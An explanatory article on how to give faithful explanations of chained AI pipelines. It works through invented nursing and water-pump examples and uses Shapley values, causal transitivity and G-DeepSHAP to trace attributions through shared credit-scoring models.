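# Faithful explanations for pipelines of different AI components

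## What an explanation of a chained AI system has to get right

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which the output of one component becomes the input of the next. In an invented home-nursing service, for example, a learned model, the predictor, uses each patient's record to estimate the risk that the patient will need hospital care within a month. A rule engine, which applies if-then rules written by people, converts the risk into a category, such as "high priority" for anyone above 35 per cent. A solver, a program that searches for an allocation within a list of limits, divides the week's nursing hours among the patients, and a planner puts the visits in order. Each component is a stage, and the values passed between stages, here the risk, the category and the hours, are called interface values.

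AI applications now usually combine several components, according to *CAFE* (2026), which presents a method for testing such systems. The components affect one another. For instance, a stronger language model may improve results only when document retrieval works well.

People need explanations of such a system for different purposes. A patient who gets one visit a week while a neighbour gets three wants to know why, and perhaps wants grounds to object. US law already requires a lender that turns down an applicant to state its "principal reasons", which must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). In a 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the procedure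 and principles it actually applied. Handing over an algorithm does not meet that duty, according to SCL's summary of the judgment, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome.

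The dispatcher who operates the nursing system has to decide this morning whether to follow the plan or override it. An engineer who hears of a missed visit has to find the stage that needs repair, and an auditor has to judge the whole system over thousands of cases. One explanation will rarely suit all three. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, give the example of an unusual treatment recommendation. The physician wants to see how it fits the biology, the patient needs more basic information, and the hospital administrator may need to know about possible bias. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, draw on a distinction between functional and structural understanding. Functional understanding, such as knowing that a switch turns on a lamp, is often enough for the dispatcher. The engineer needs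 structural understanding, like the knowledge of electricity that someone needs to repair other circuits.

### The usual form of explanation at each stage

A stage explanation accounts for one stage's output in terms of that stage's own input. For a predictor, the common form is an attribution: a number for each input saying how much it contributed to the output. Many methods compute attributions from the Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Let *N* be the set of *n* inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when the inputs in *S* take the values of the case at hand and all the others take the values of a reference case, the baseline. The Shapley value of input *i* is then

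$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket holds the change that input *i* makes when it joins the inputs in *S*, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before it. Along any single order the changes add up to the full distance from the baseline's output to the output for the case, so their averages do too:

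$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

Suppose the baseline patient has a risk of 10 per cent. A recent fall alone raises it to 20, living alone raises it to 15, and the two together raise it to 40. The fall adds 10 points if it is counted first and 25 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 17.5. Living alone adds 5 or 20, which gives 12.5. The two values sum to 30, the difference between the patient's risk and the baseline. A different baseline would have given different numbers. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for credit denials by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo. The researchers use the profile of an approved applicant as the baseline and name the factors with the largest contributions as the reasons for the denial.

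The natural form of explanation for a rule engine is a rule trace, which lists the rules that fired and the facts that triggered them, for example, "Risk is 40 per cent; rule 12 assigns high priority above 35 per cent."

To explain to a patient why the solver could not grant a request, the system needs a conflict set, which is a group of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but can be if any one of them is dropped. For example, if the service has 40 nursing hours and three patients must each receive at least 15, those four constraints form a conflict set.

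People tend to question a plan by comparing it with an alternative. For example, they might ask, "Why does the nurse visit Mrs Ahmed before Mr Brown?" A planner can generate an answer to this kind of question, called a contrastive question, by comparing the two plans: "In the reverse order, the nurse would reach Mrs Ahmed after her insulin is due." Methods differ in how they construct the alternative plan, but the answer doesn't need to describe the planner's search. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) separates explanations of the planning algorithm, which mostly help its designers, from explanations of the plan's properties, which anyone can check without knowing how the planner found the plan.

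### What a rule trace leaves out

A rule trace records the steps the program took, so it seems the most secure of the four forms, but researchers working on expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the 1970s and 1980s, found its limit early. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections, could display its reasoning on request. When it prompted the physician to enter whether a patient was a "compromised host" (a person with weakened defences), the physician could type WHY to see the rule that needed the fact. Typing WHY again showed the goal behind that rule, and so on up to identifying the organism causing the meningitis.

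Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, tried to use these traces to teach medical students and was surprised by how limited they were. For example, one MYCIN rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug deposits in growing bone and can permanently blacken the teeth. The rule base didn't include this reason, which MYCIN didn't need to work correctly. The traces also couldn't justify the order of MYCIN's questions. The program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, so often a question came first only because of its rule's number.

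Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, made the same point with the example of a cook who can follow a recipe and bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, and they asked Swartout questions aloud as they used it. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, which a translation of its code into English could answer. Others wanted a justification. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. XPLAIN supplied such justifications by automatically generating the advisory program from medical facts and treatment principles and recording each step.

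Even a recorded reason for a rule doesn't establish that the rule is correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, withdrew the earlier view that a justification objectively documents why a rule is correct, and described it instead as an after-the-fact design rationale that helps later readers see why someone wrote the rule. In the nursing pipeline, the trace establishes that 40 exceeded 35. Judging whether 35 is the right threshold requires input from the people who set it and evidence about patients on either side of it.

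### Faithful to what?

An explanation is faithful if the factors it says mattered did matter to what the system computed, for the question asked. It is easy to overlook that faithfulness depends on the question. Suppose the rule engine assigns high priority to anyone whose risk is above 35 per cent or who has just left hospital, and a patient meets both conditions. The service tells her that she has priority because she has just left hospital. This explanation is faithful if she asked whether leaving hospital was enough to give her priority, but misleading if she asked whether she would have lost priority without it, because her risk alone would have qualified her.

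Researchers use versions of both tests. Sufficiency measures how well the named inputs support the output on their own, and comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls without them. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, which they do not consider a measurement error. An explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a list of important inputs does not determine what that claim is. The explanation's purpose and setting have to determine it.

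*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that, for every task, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This test is useful, but someone still has to choose the related inputs, and that choice determines which question the explanation has to answer. Readers also have their own questions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a conversational system for people who draw conclusions that an explanation cannot support. When the system detects a mismatch, it first states what the explanation covers and why the reader's inference goes beyond it.

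Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human ratings of an explanation's quality as a test of faithfulness, arguing that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

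Faithfulness also does not depend on whether the output is correct. An engineer tracing a bad decision needs an accurate account of how the system reached it. Conversely, a scientific model can predict perfectly even if it works differently from nature. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares two models that predict perfectly, only one of which shares the structure of the phenomenon. Each has a faithful explanation, but a scientist who reads the other model's explanation as a description of nature will believe something false. For the nursing service, a faithful attribution to "lives alone" shows that the model used that fact, not that living alone puts people in hospital.

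### A limit on complete faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would prove strictly faithful everywhere, and asked for degrees of faithfulness instead. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, have since proved an impossibility result for the strictest standard. Four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The environment is complex, in the sense that even someone who has the input would need a long program to produce the right output.
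- The AI performs well, giving high probability to the right outputs.
- The explanation is interpretable. Suzuki and Wang require only that it be short, since nobody can take in a text beyond a certain length.
- The explanation is completely faithful: from it, a fixed program can compute the probability of every possible output to any precision.

Write *Q* for the probabilities the AI assigns, ℓ for the encoded length of the explanation for a given input, and *C*(*Y*|*X*) for the length of the shortest program that produces the right output *Y* from the input *X*. On average over cases, and with a constant *c*,

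$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y\mid X)]+\mathbb{E}[\ell+2\log(\ell+1)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[C(Y\mid X)]+c.$$

The first term is small when the AI performs well. As in data compression, a completely faithful explanation and a short code that picks out the right output from the AI's probabilities amount to a program for producing that output, so together they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. If the environment is complex and the AI is good, the explanation has to be long. A model's weights would be a complete explanation, but the weights of a small language model with seven billion parameters, at eight bits each, take up 56 billion bits. By Suzuki and Wang's estimate of reading speed, reading them day and night would take about fourteen years.

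Many explanations are still possible under this result. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application or, where weaker performance is acceptable, using a simpler model that people can describe in full. Within a pipeline, the inequality is a real constraint on systems that generate long text or images, but it sets no meaningful limit on those that output a yes or a no. A very short program can always produce either answer, so the right-hand side never exceeds a constant. The result does not apply to an explanation that truthfully answers one question about one decision, because such an explanation is not meant to reproduce the system's full behaviour.

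### Joining the stages

There are two ways to explain a whole pipeline. A composed explanation combines the explanations of the individual stages. Nolle, Stahl and El-Mihoub (2023), in *On Explanations for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence*, sketch this for systems of several AI components. Each component sends its explanation to an "Explanation Mixer", which produces the overall one. They leave how the mixer should combine them as an open research question. An end-to-end explanation treats the pipeline as a single box and shows how its final output responds to changes in its first inputs. For the nursing service, that means editing a patient's record, rerunning all four stages and checking whether the visits change. This directly tests what the patient cares about, but it does not show the engineer which stage to repair.

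Operators and engineers tend to want the composed account because it shows the pipeline's stages. Explaining each model separately does not provide a composed account. Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken (2025) observe in *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems* that the overall architecture can stay opaque even after each model has become clearer.

A composed explanation can go wrong in three places. One is in the explanation of a single stage. For example, an attribution method may credit "lives alone" with influence it did not have on the predictor's output.

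An explanation also has to get the interface between stages right, because two true explanations may not fit together there. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that explanations of different components take different forms. A mathematical rule can carry attributions back through a chain of numerical models, but a rule trace and a conflict set have no common unit that would allow this. In the nursing case, the attribution explains a 30-point rise in risk, but the solver received only the words "high priority" and would have treated risks of 36 and 90 per cent the same way. A reader who joins the two explanations may wrongly conclude that the patient received the hours because of her exact risk.

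The last is narration, the step that turns formal results into sentences for a reader. Language models increasingly do this work, and they can write persuasive sentences that the results don't support. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses a language model to narrate attributions computed by a separate method, then splits the text into single claims and checks each one. Checking a narrative against its attributions can expose unsupported claims, but if the attributions are wrong, the narrative can pass the check and still mislead the reader.

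## A four-stage example where true stage explanations give a misleading account

A constructed example that can be worked out by hand shows how stage explanations that are all true can mislead when someone joins them. A water company has three pumps that need repairs and one crew with six hours to work. The company's AI pipeline has the same four stages as the invented nursing service.

The predictor estimates each pump's risk of failure. It starts from 0.10, adds 0.16 if the pump vibrates heavily and adds 0.06 if the pump is old. Pump A is old and vibrates heavily, so its risk is 0.32. Pumps B and C have neither problem and stay at 0.10. The rule engine marks a pump as urgent if its risk is 0.30 or more. An urgent repair is compulsory and due by the end of hour 4. The solver then fills the six hours with the jobs that have the highest total value.

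| Pump | Hours needed | Value of repair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 4 |

The planner puts the chosen jobs in order, shortest first unless a deadline forbids it.

Because A is urgent, the solver has to include it. That leaves two hours, which is enough for C but not B, so the crew repairs A and C, worth 7 in total. The company postpones B. Without the urgent flag, the solver would have chosen B and C, which take five hours and are worth 9. The planner would normally send the crew to C first, but then A would not be finished until hour 6, so the crew repairs A first.

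Each stage has a true explanation:

- **Predictor:** A's risk is 0.22 higher than that of a newer pump with normal vibration. Vibration accounts for 0.16 of the difference and age for 0.06.
- **Rule engine:** A's risk of 0.32 is at least 0.30, so A is urgent.
- **Solver:** A is compulsory, and the crew cannot repair both A and B in six hours.
- **Planner:** A comes before C because in the reverse order A would finish two hours late.

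### Two ways to divide the responsibility

Suppose the manager of the site that relies on pump B asks why the pump has to wait. The explanations joined together imply that B has to wait because A is urgent, A is urgent because its risk is high, and its risk is high mostly because of vibration.

To put numbers on this answer, count B's postponement as 1 and its repair as 0. The change from 0 to 1 came entirely through A's risk, which rose by 0.22. Dividing it in proportion to each feature's part in that rise gives

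$$\text{vibration: }\frac{0.16}{0.22}\approx 73\%,\qquad \text{age: }\frac{0.06}{0.22}\approx 27\%.$$

The rule that Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) propose in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* gives the same split.

An end-to-end explanation starts instead from the pump's features and reruns all four stages for every combination of them.

| Pump A | Risk | Urgent? | Crew repairs | B postponed |
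|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer, normal vibration | 0.10 | No | B and C | 0 |
| Newer, high vibration | 0.26 | No | B and C | 0 |
| Old, normal vibration | 0.16 | No | B and C | 0 |
| Old, high vibration | 0.32 | Yes | A and C | 1 |

With two inputs there are only two orders in which to add them, so the Shapley value of vibration is

$$\phi_{\text{vibration}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{vibration})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{both})-v(\text{age})\bigr]=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12.$$

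The same calculation for age also gives one half, so the split is 50 to 50. Removing either feature takes the risk below 0.30 and puts B back in the plan. A manager who relied on the 73 per cent figure would think A's age was a minor factor, yet a newer pump with the same vibration would not have displaced B.

The two splits differ because of the threshold. The predictor's split stays at 73 to 27 wherever the company sets the threshold, but the split for B's postponement depends on which features A needs to reach the threshold.

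| Threshold for "urgent" | What makes A urgent | Vibration | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.26, up to 0.32 | Only both features together | 50% | 50% |
| Above 0.16, up to 0.26 | Vibration, with or without age | 100% | 0% |
| Above 0.10, up to 0.16 | Either feature alone | 50% | 50% |

The end-to-end split also has a weakness, as the top and bottom rows show. It is 50 to 50 in both, even though removing the vibration would get B repaired at a threshold of 0.30 but not at 0.15, where age alone would keep A urgent.

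Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, found the same ambiguity with real loan data. They trained a model on loans from the platform Lending Club and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 23 per cent. For one refused applicant, they considered only loan amount and income, and each had a Shapley value of 0.5 for the decision. Changing either to the average would have secured the loan. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have had to change both, but the Shapley values would still have been 0.5 each.

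They recommend listing every smallest set of inputs whose change would reverse the decision. For pump A at a threshold of 0.30, the list has two entries, "normal vibration" and "newer pump", because either change alone would reverse the decision. At 0.15 it has one entry containing both, because both changes are needed. The list therefore distinguishes two cases that the percentages do not.

Their test on a system with two models is closer to a pipeline. They used data from a veterans' charity to simulate a mailing. One model estimated each household's probability of donating, another estimated the size of the donation, and the 5 per cent of households with the highest product of the two were sent a letter. For one of these households, the average size of past gifts had a negative attribution in the model of donation size, which suggests that it counted against a mailing. Yet it appeared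 in all six sets of inputs whose change would have reversed the decision. An attribution averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, and here the average hid a decisive effect in the combinations that mattered for the decision.

### An upstream cause that makes no difference

Now suppose repairing pump A is worth 6 instead of 3. A and C together are worth 10, and B and C are still worth 9. The solver therefore chooses A and C whether or not A is urgent.

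All four stage explanations remain true. A is still compulsory and still leaves too little time for B. Joined as before, the explanations trace B's postponement to A's risk score, and from there to vibration and age. If the manager is asking whether B would have been repaired had A's risk been low, this account gives the wrong answer. Re-solving with the flag off still gives a plan with A and C, so B's postponement does not depend on the flag. The joined explanations attribute it to the flag anyway because each describes only what its stage did, not what the stage would have done with different inputs.

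The risk score still explains why the crew visits A before C. With the flag off, the planner would put C's two-hour job first and C would be working again by hour 2. With the flag on, C has to wait until hour 6. The chain from vibration to flag is therefore a faithful explanation for the people waiting for pump C, but not for those waiting for pump B.

Philosophers have long debated whether causation carries through a chain in this way. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) discusses an engineer who flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would arrive either way. The flip caused the train to take the right-hand track, and taking that track brought it to the station, but in the simplest model of the story the flip did not cause the arrival.

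Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives a condition for safely joining two causal links. It concerns "but-for" causes, those without which the effect would not have happened. In one example, a man plans to set off a bomb by pressing a button with his right hand. A dog bites that hand, so he uses his left, and the bomb goes off. Without the bite he would not have used his left hand, and without the press there would have been no explosion, yet the bite did not cause the explosion. The second link compares pressing the button with not pressing it at all, and the man would have pressed it whether or not the dog bit him.

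Pump A follows the same pattern when its repair is worth 6. The flag determines whether A is in the plan because it is compulsory or because of its value. B's postponement depends on whether A is in the plan, and A is in the plan with or without the flag.

Halpern proves that when both links pass the but-for test, the whole chain passes if and only if some change to the first event changes the middle event in a way that alters the outcome while the first change stays in place. An engineer can apply this to a pipeline by changing the upstream value, recording what the next stage actually produces, and using that output as the alternative when explaining the stage after it. When A's repair is worth 3, turning the flag off removes A from the plan and brings B back, so the whole chain passes.

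The requirement to keep the first change in place matters when an early stage also affects the outcome by a second route. In another of Halpern's examples, a doctor treats a patient on Monday, so a colleague does not treat him on Tuesday. Two doses would kill him, so he is alive because Tuesday's doctor did not treat him. It doesn't follow that Monday's treatment kept him alive, since without it he would have had a single dose on Tuesday and survived. The same requirement would matter in a pipeline where the predictor's score went to both the rule engine and the solver.

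### Where rerunning also fails

Rerunning the pipeline with one thing changed gives the right answer about the flag, but it can miss causes when either one is enough to produce the result. With the flag on, lowering the value of A's repair from 6 to 3 doesn't bring B back either, because A is still compulsory. Changing one thing at a time would therefore suggest that neither the flag nor the value contributes to B's postponement, even though changing both puts B back in the plan.

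Halpern and Pearl describe a forest fire with the same structure. Two arsonists each drop a lit match, and either match would have been enough to start the fire. Neither match is a cause under a plain but-for test. Both are causes under Halpern and Pearl's own definition, because the fire would have depended on each match if the other had not been lit. By that definition, the flag is also a cause of B's postponement if the value of A's repair could have been 3, but not if the value is a fixed part of the background. Halpern and Pearl accept that the answer depends on the model, and think the argument should be about which possibilities deserve consideration. The site manager has no say over the values, so it is more useful to tell them that B would have waited anyway. An auditor reviewing how the company sets both values and thresholds needs to know that either was enough.

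Shapley values and rerunning can both fail on a simpler pipeline. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, tends to divide the responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit, although the bank never looked at her credit. Rerunning the decision with one fact changed at a time finds no cause, because Alice would have failed the check as a man with the same credit and would still have been rejected as a woman with good credit.

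We can identify the cause by changing her gender while holding fixed the intermediate fact that she did not fail a credit check. A man who had not failed the check would have received the loan, so her gender caused the denial. Holding intermediate facts fixed requires seeing inside the system, which is one reason to keep each stage's record instead of treating the pipeline as a single box.

Deciding which facts to hold fixed is difficult because the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of facts. Urbaniak and colleagues sample these choices and average the results into a graded score, which ranks Alice's gender above her credit. When they hold nothing fixed, the ranking reverses. Their method requires a causal model of the system that can simulate what would have happened. If the cause is detectable only under a rare choice, finding it by sampling can take as much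 computation as trying every choice.

### Uncertainty that disappears at the threshold

Suppose the predictor's estimates, including A's risk of 0.32, can be off by up to 0.04 in either direction. A's true risk could then be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.36, a range that includes the threshold. If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a 25 per cent chance that A should not be urgent. With the repair again worth 3, an error of this size is enough to move A from the first job of the day to no visit. Conversely, a pump with an estimated risk of 0.28 has a 25 per cent chance of deserving a flag it did not get.

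None of this appears in the rule trace. The trace "0.32 is at least 0.30, so A is urgent" is correct, but it has the same form as the trace for a pump with a risk of 0.90, where an error of 0.04 could not change the flag. The solver receives only the flag, so its explanation cannot show that the flag was uncertain.

Attributions for the decision are also unstable near the threshold. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) derives Shapley values for simple two-input models. It finds that the most important input for the score is sometimes not the most important for the accept-or-reject decision based on it, and that the values for the decision jump at the cut-off. If vibration had added 0.13 to pump A's risk instead of 0.16, the risk would have been 0.29. The two features' attributions for B's postponement would have dropped from one half each to zero, while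 those for the score would barely have changed.

Errors also build up from stage to stage. If each of three stages has a 90 per cent chance of including the right answer among those it offers, and the stages fail independently, all three succeed only 72.9 per cent of the time. This figure comes from *PASC* (2026), which presents a method for giving guarantees about whole language-processing pipelines. Without knowing how often the failures coincide, an engineer can guarantee only 70 per cent.

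In principle, a pipeline can carry a measure of uncertainty from step to step, so that later estimates depend on earlier ones. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes methods for doing this, but the theory is young. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025), which concerns software for particle physics, separates the uncertainty a stage adds from the uncertainty it inherits, but reports no earlier theoretical analysis for pipelines of deep-learning models. The pump company's case is easier because a fixed rule adds no uncertainty of its own. The rule engine could simply pass on "urgent, with a 25 per cent chance of error", and the dispatcher would know that this flag should be checked.

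### Probabilistic argumentation as a common language

In *Reconciling Explanations in Multi-Model Systems through Probabilistic Argumentation*, Hong and Fan (2024) propose a common unit for connected models. They express every model's output as a probabilistic rule, which gives the probability of a conclusion when certain conditions hold.

Their example is a system of four models for diagnosing brain disease. One model reads a brain scan and gives a 0.7 probability of a brain abnormality. Another reads a cognitive test and gives a 0.6 probability of a cognitive abnormality. The diagnosis model gives early Alzheimer's disease a probability of 0.6 if the brain is abnormal and 0.5 if cognition is abnormal. The fourth model estimates the general risk of brain disease from the scan result and plays no part in the diagnosis. Writing *B* for the brain abnormality, *C* for the cognitive abnormality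 and *D* for the diagnosis, the rules require that

$$P(B)=0.7,\quad P(C)=0.6,\quad P(D\wedge B)=0.6\times0.7=0.42,\quad P(D\wedge C)=0.5\times0.6=0.30.$$

The three findings can be present or absent in eight combinations. A holistic explanation, in Hong and Fan's terms, is a set of probabilities for all eight that satisfies these equations. Infinitely many sets do, so they offer three criteria for choosing one. The "optimistic" criterion makes the diagnosis as probable as possible, and the "pessimistic" criterion makes it as improbable as possible. The third maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, in order to assume as little as possible beyond the rules. Adding up their figures gives Alzheimer's a probability of 0.70, 0.42 and about 0.55 respectively. This range is useful to a clinician because it shows how uncertain the diagnosis remains given the four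 models.

The framework is meant for questions such as how probable a diagnosis is when one model finds a brain abnormality and another finds a cognitive one. The criteria can give surprising answers. In Hong and Fan's figures, the probability of Alzheimer's given both abnormalities is 0.17/0.45, or 38 per cent, under the optimistic criterion and 0.30/0.44, or 68 per cent, under the pessimistic one. The optimistic criterion gives these patients the lower probability, even though it makes the diagnosis most probable overall.

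The paper also contains a small example of faulty narration. Hong and Fan report a probability of 0.07 that a patient with an abnormal brain and normal cognition has Alzheimer's. In their equations, 0.07 is the probability for a patient with a normal brain and abnormal cognition, and the probability for the patient they describe is 0.19.

The framework takes the system's outside inputs as known facts, so it cannot show which part of a scan mattered. It also assumes that two outputs are independent unless one feeds into the other, directly or through other models. This is hard to accept for the diagnosis and the general risk estimate, which both depend on the same scan result. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of models, and the framework assumes independence partly to keep it manageable. Hong and Fan support the framework with only this worked example, and do not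 test it on a real system or with users.

The pump pipeline fits the format easily. One rule gives A a 0.75 probability of being truly urgent, and another makes B's postponement certain if A is urgent. From these two rules alone, the probability that B is postponed is between 0.75 and 1. It is 0.75 if A's repair is worth 3, and 1 if it is worth 6. To determine which applies, someone has to re-solve with the flag off and add the resulting rule for the case in which A is not urgent.

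## Passing feature attributions between companies' models in lending and hiring

The water company owned all four stages of its pipeline and could rerun them together. In lending, the stages often belong to different companies. A credit agency turns a person's payment history into a score, and a bank feeds that score into its own model. If each company keeps its model secret, neither can rerun the whole pipeline. When the bank refuses a loan, it can truthfully tell the applicant that her credit score was too low, but it may not know why the score was low.

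The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on two disputes in which one company calculated the score and another acted on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its partners made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court's findings, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally could not, because it lacks the information. The second dispute is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, known as the Dun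 & Bradstreet case. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check. According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, the company's description of its procedure must allow the customer to understand which of her personal data went into the decision.

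An explanation of a credit score covers only the scoring company's model. An applicant who wants to know how much a late payment contributed to a loan refusal needs an explanation that traces the refusal through both the lender's model and the scoring company's.

### Propagating an attribution back through the stages

Chen and colleagues propose a method called G-DeepSHAP, which starts with the attributions for the last stage and passes them back to the pipeline's first inputs. One of its main intended uses is with consumer scores, which rate a person's credit, fraud or health risk and which other companies' models take as inputs.

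Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.55 probability of repaying a loan, against 0.75 for the baseline applicant. The bank attributes 0.05 of the shortfall to her income and 0.15 to her credit score, which is 60 points below the baseline. The credit agency attributes 45 of those points to a late payment and 15 to a short credit history. Each missing point accounts for 0.15/60 = 0.0025 of the shortfall, so the late payment accounts for 0.1125 and the short history for 0.0375. Together with the 0.05 for income, these add up to the full 0.20.

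For the general rule, number the stages *h*₁ to *h*ₖ in the order in which they run, and let *f*ᵢ(*x*) be the values that come out of stage *i* when the pipeline's first inputs are *x*. Write *x*ᵉ for the applicant's inputs and *x*ᵇ for the baseline's. Then

$$\psi^{k}=\hat\phi(h_k,x^e,x^b),\qquad \psi^{i}=\hat\phi(h_i,x^e,x^b)\,\Bigl(\psi^{i+1}\oslash\bigl(f_i(x^e)-f_i(x^b)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here φ̂ is a table of one stage's attributions, with a row for each input and a column for each output. The list ψⁱ contains each stage *i* input's share of the change in the pipeline's final output. The symbol ⊘ divides each item in one list by the matching item in the other, and gives zero wherever the divisor is zero. In the example, this division produces the 0.0025 per point, and multiplying by φ̂ turns the 45 points into 0.1125.

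Chen and colleagues prove that the contributions always add up to the full change in the final output, as long as each stage's own attributions add up for that stage. The proof works backwards from the last stage, where this is true by assumption. At an earlier stage, let Δₘ be the change in interface value *m*. The attributions in column *m* of the table add up to Δₘ, so

$$\sum_j\psi^i_j=\sum_m\Bigl(\sum_j\hat\phi_{jm}\Bigr)\frac{\psi^{i+1}_m}{\Delta_m}=\sum_m\Delta_m\frac{\psi^{i+1}_m}{\Delta_m}=\sum_m\psi^{i+1}_m.$$

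The attributions of the features behind the credit score therefore add up to exactly the amount that the bank attributed to the score. No attribution is lost where Δₘ is zero, because an input that is the same as in the baseline has a Shapley value of zero.

### Averaging over many baselines

A single baseline can distort the result. Chen and colleagues show this with an image classifier. When the baseline is an all-black picture, the black parts of an object receive almost no credit, even if the object is a black horse. They instead calculate the attributions separately for every baseline and then average them. If a feature receives *a*(*b*) in comparison with baseline *b*, its average over a set *D* of baselines is

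$$\bar a=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b\in D}a(b).$$

Comparing the applicant with one average person is quicker than averaging separate comparisons with several people, but the results can differ if the model is nonlinear. Suppose a model outputs 1 for debts above 10,000 euros and 0 otherwise. The applicant owes 20,000, and the two baseline applicants owe nothing and 18,000. Her debt gets an attribution of 1 compared with the first and 0 compared with the second, which averages to 0.5. Compared with their average debt of 9,000, it gets 1. Only 0.5 equals the difference between the model's output for her and its average output for the two baseline applicants.

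The choice of baselines also determines which comparison the attributions explain. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When the baselines came from the general population, his age and sex were prominent. When they were other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. They recommend choosing baselines who resemble the subject in unchangeable features, such as age. In lending, an applicant may want to be compared with people who got the loan, while an auditor may prefer a comparison with all applicants.

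### What the companies exchange

The calculation for one applicant runs as follows when a bank buys a credit score and a fraud score:

1. The bank attributes its model's output to its own features and to the two scores.
2. It sends the credit score's attribution to the credit agency and the fraud score's to the fraud company.
3. Each company divides the amount it received among its own features, using the rule above, and returns the result.
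4. The bank gives the applicant an explanation in terms of the original features.

General-purpose methods for estimating Shapley values would need to run the whole pipeline on altered inputs. This requires access to all the models, but no company sees another's model.

The companies have to cooperate and use the same baselines. The amount per point differs between baselines, so the bank has to send a separate attribution for each one, and every company needs records for the same reference people. The credit agency also has to tell the bank which features changed the score, which is the kind of information SCHUFA withheld.

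### A simulated loan pipeline

Chen and colleagues simulated this exchange, acting as all three companies themselves. They used the HELOC data set, which contains anonymised applications from real homeowners for credit secured on their homes. The models predict whether an applicant will repay within two years. The team removed the data set's ready-made risk estimate because it was opaque, then divided the remaining 22 features among three models.

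| Model | Type | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Decision trees | 3 features, such as the age of the oldest credit account |
| Credit | Neural network | 9 features, mostly about missed payments and the number of accounts |
| Bank | Decision trees | The other 10 features and both scores |

Chen and colleagues trained the "fraud" model to predict repayment, so the simulation has no information about fraud. The pipeline is also only moderately accurate. Given one applicant who repaid and one who didn't, it ranks them correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

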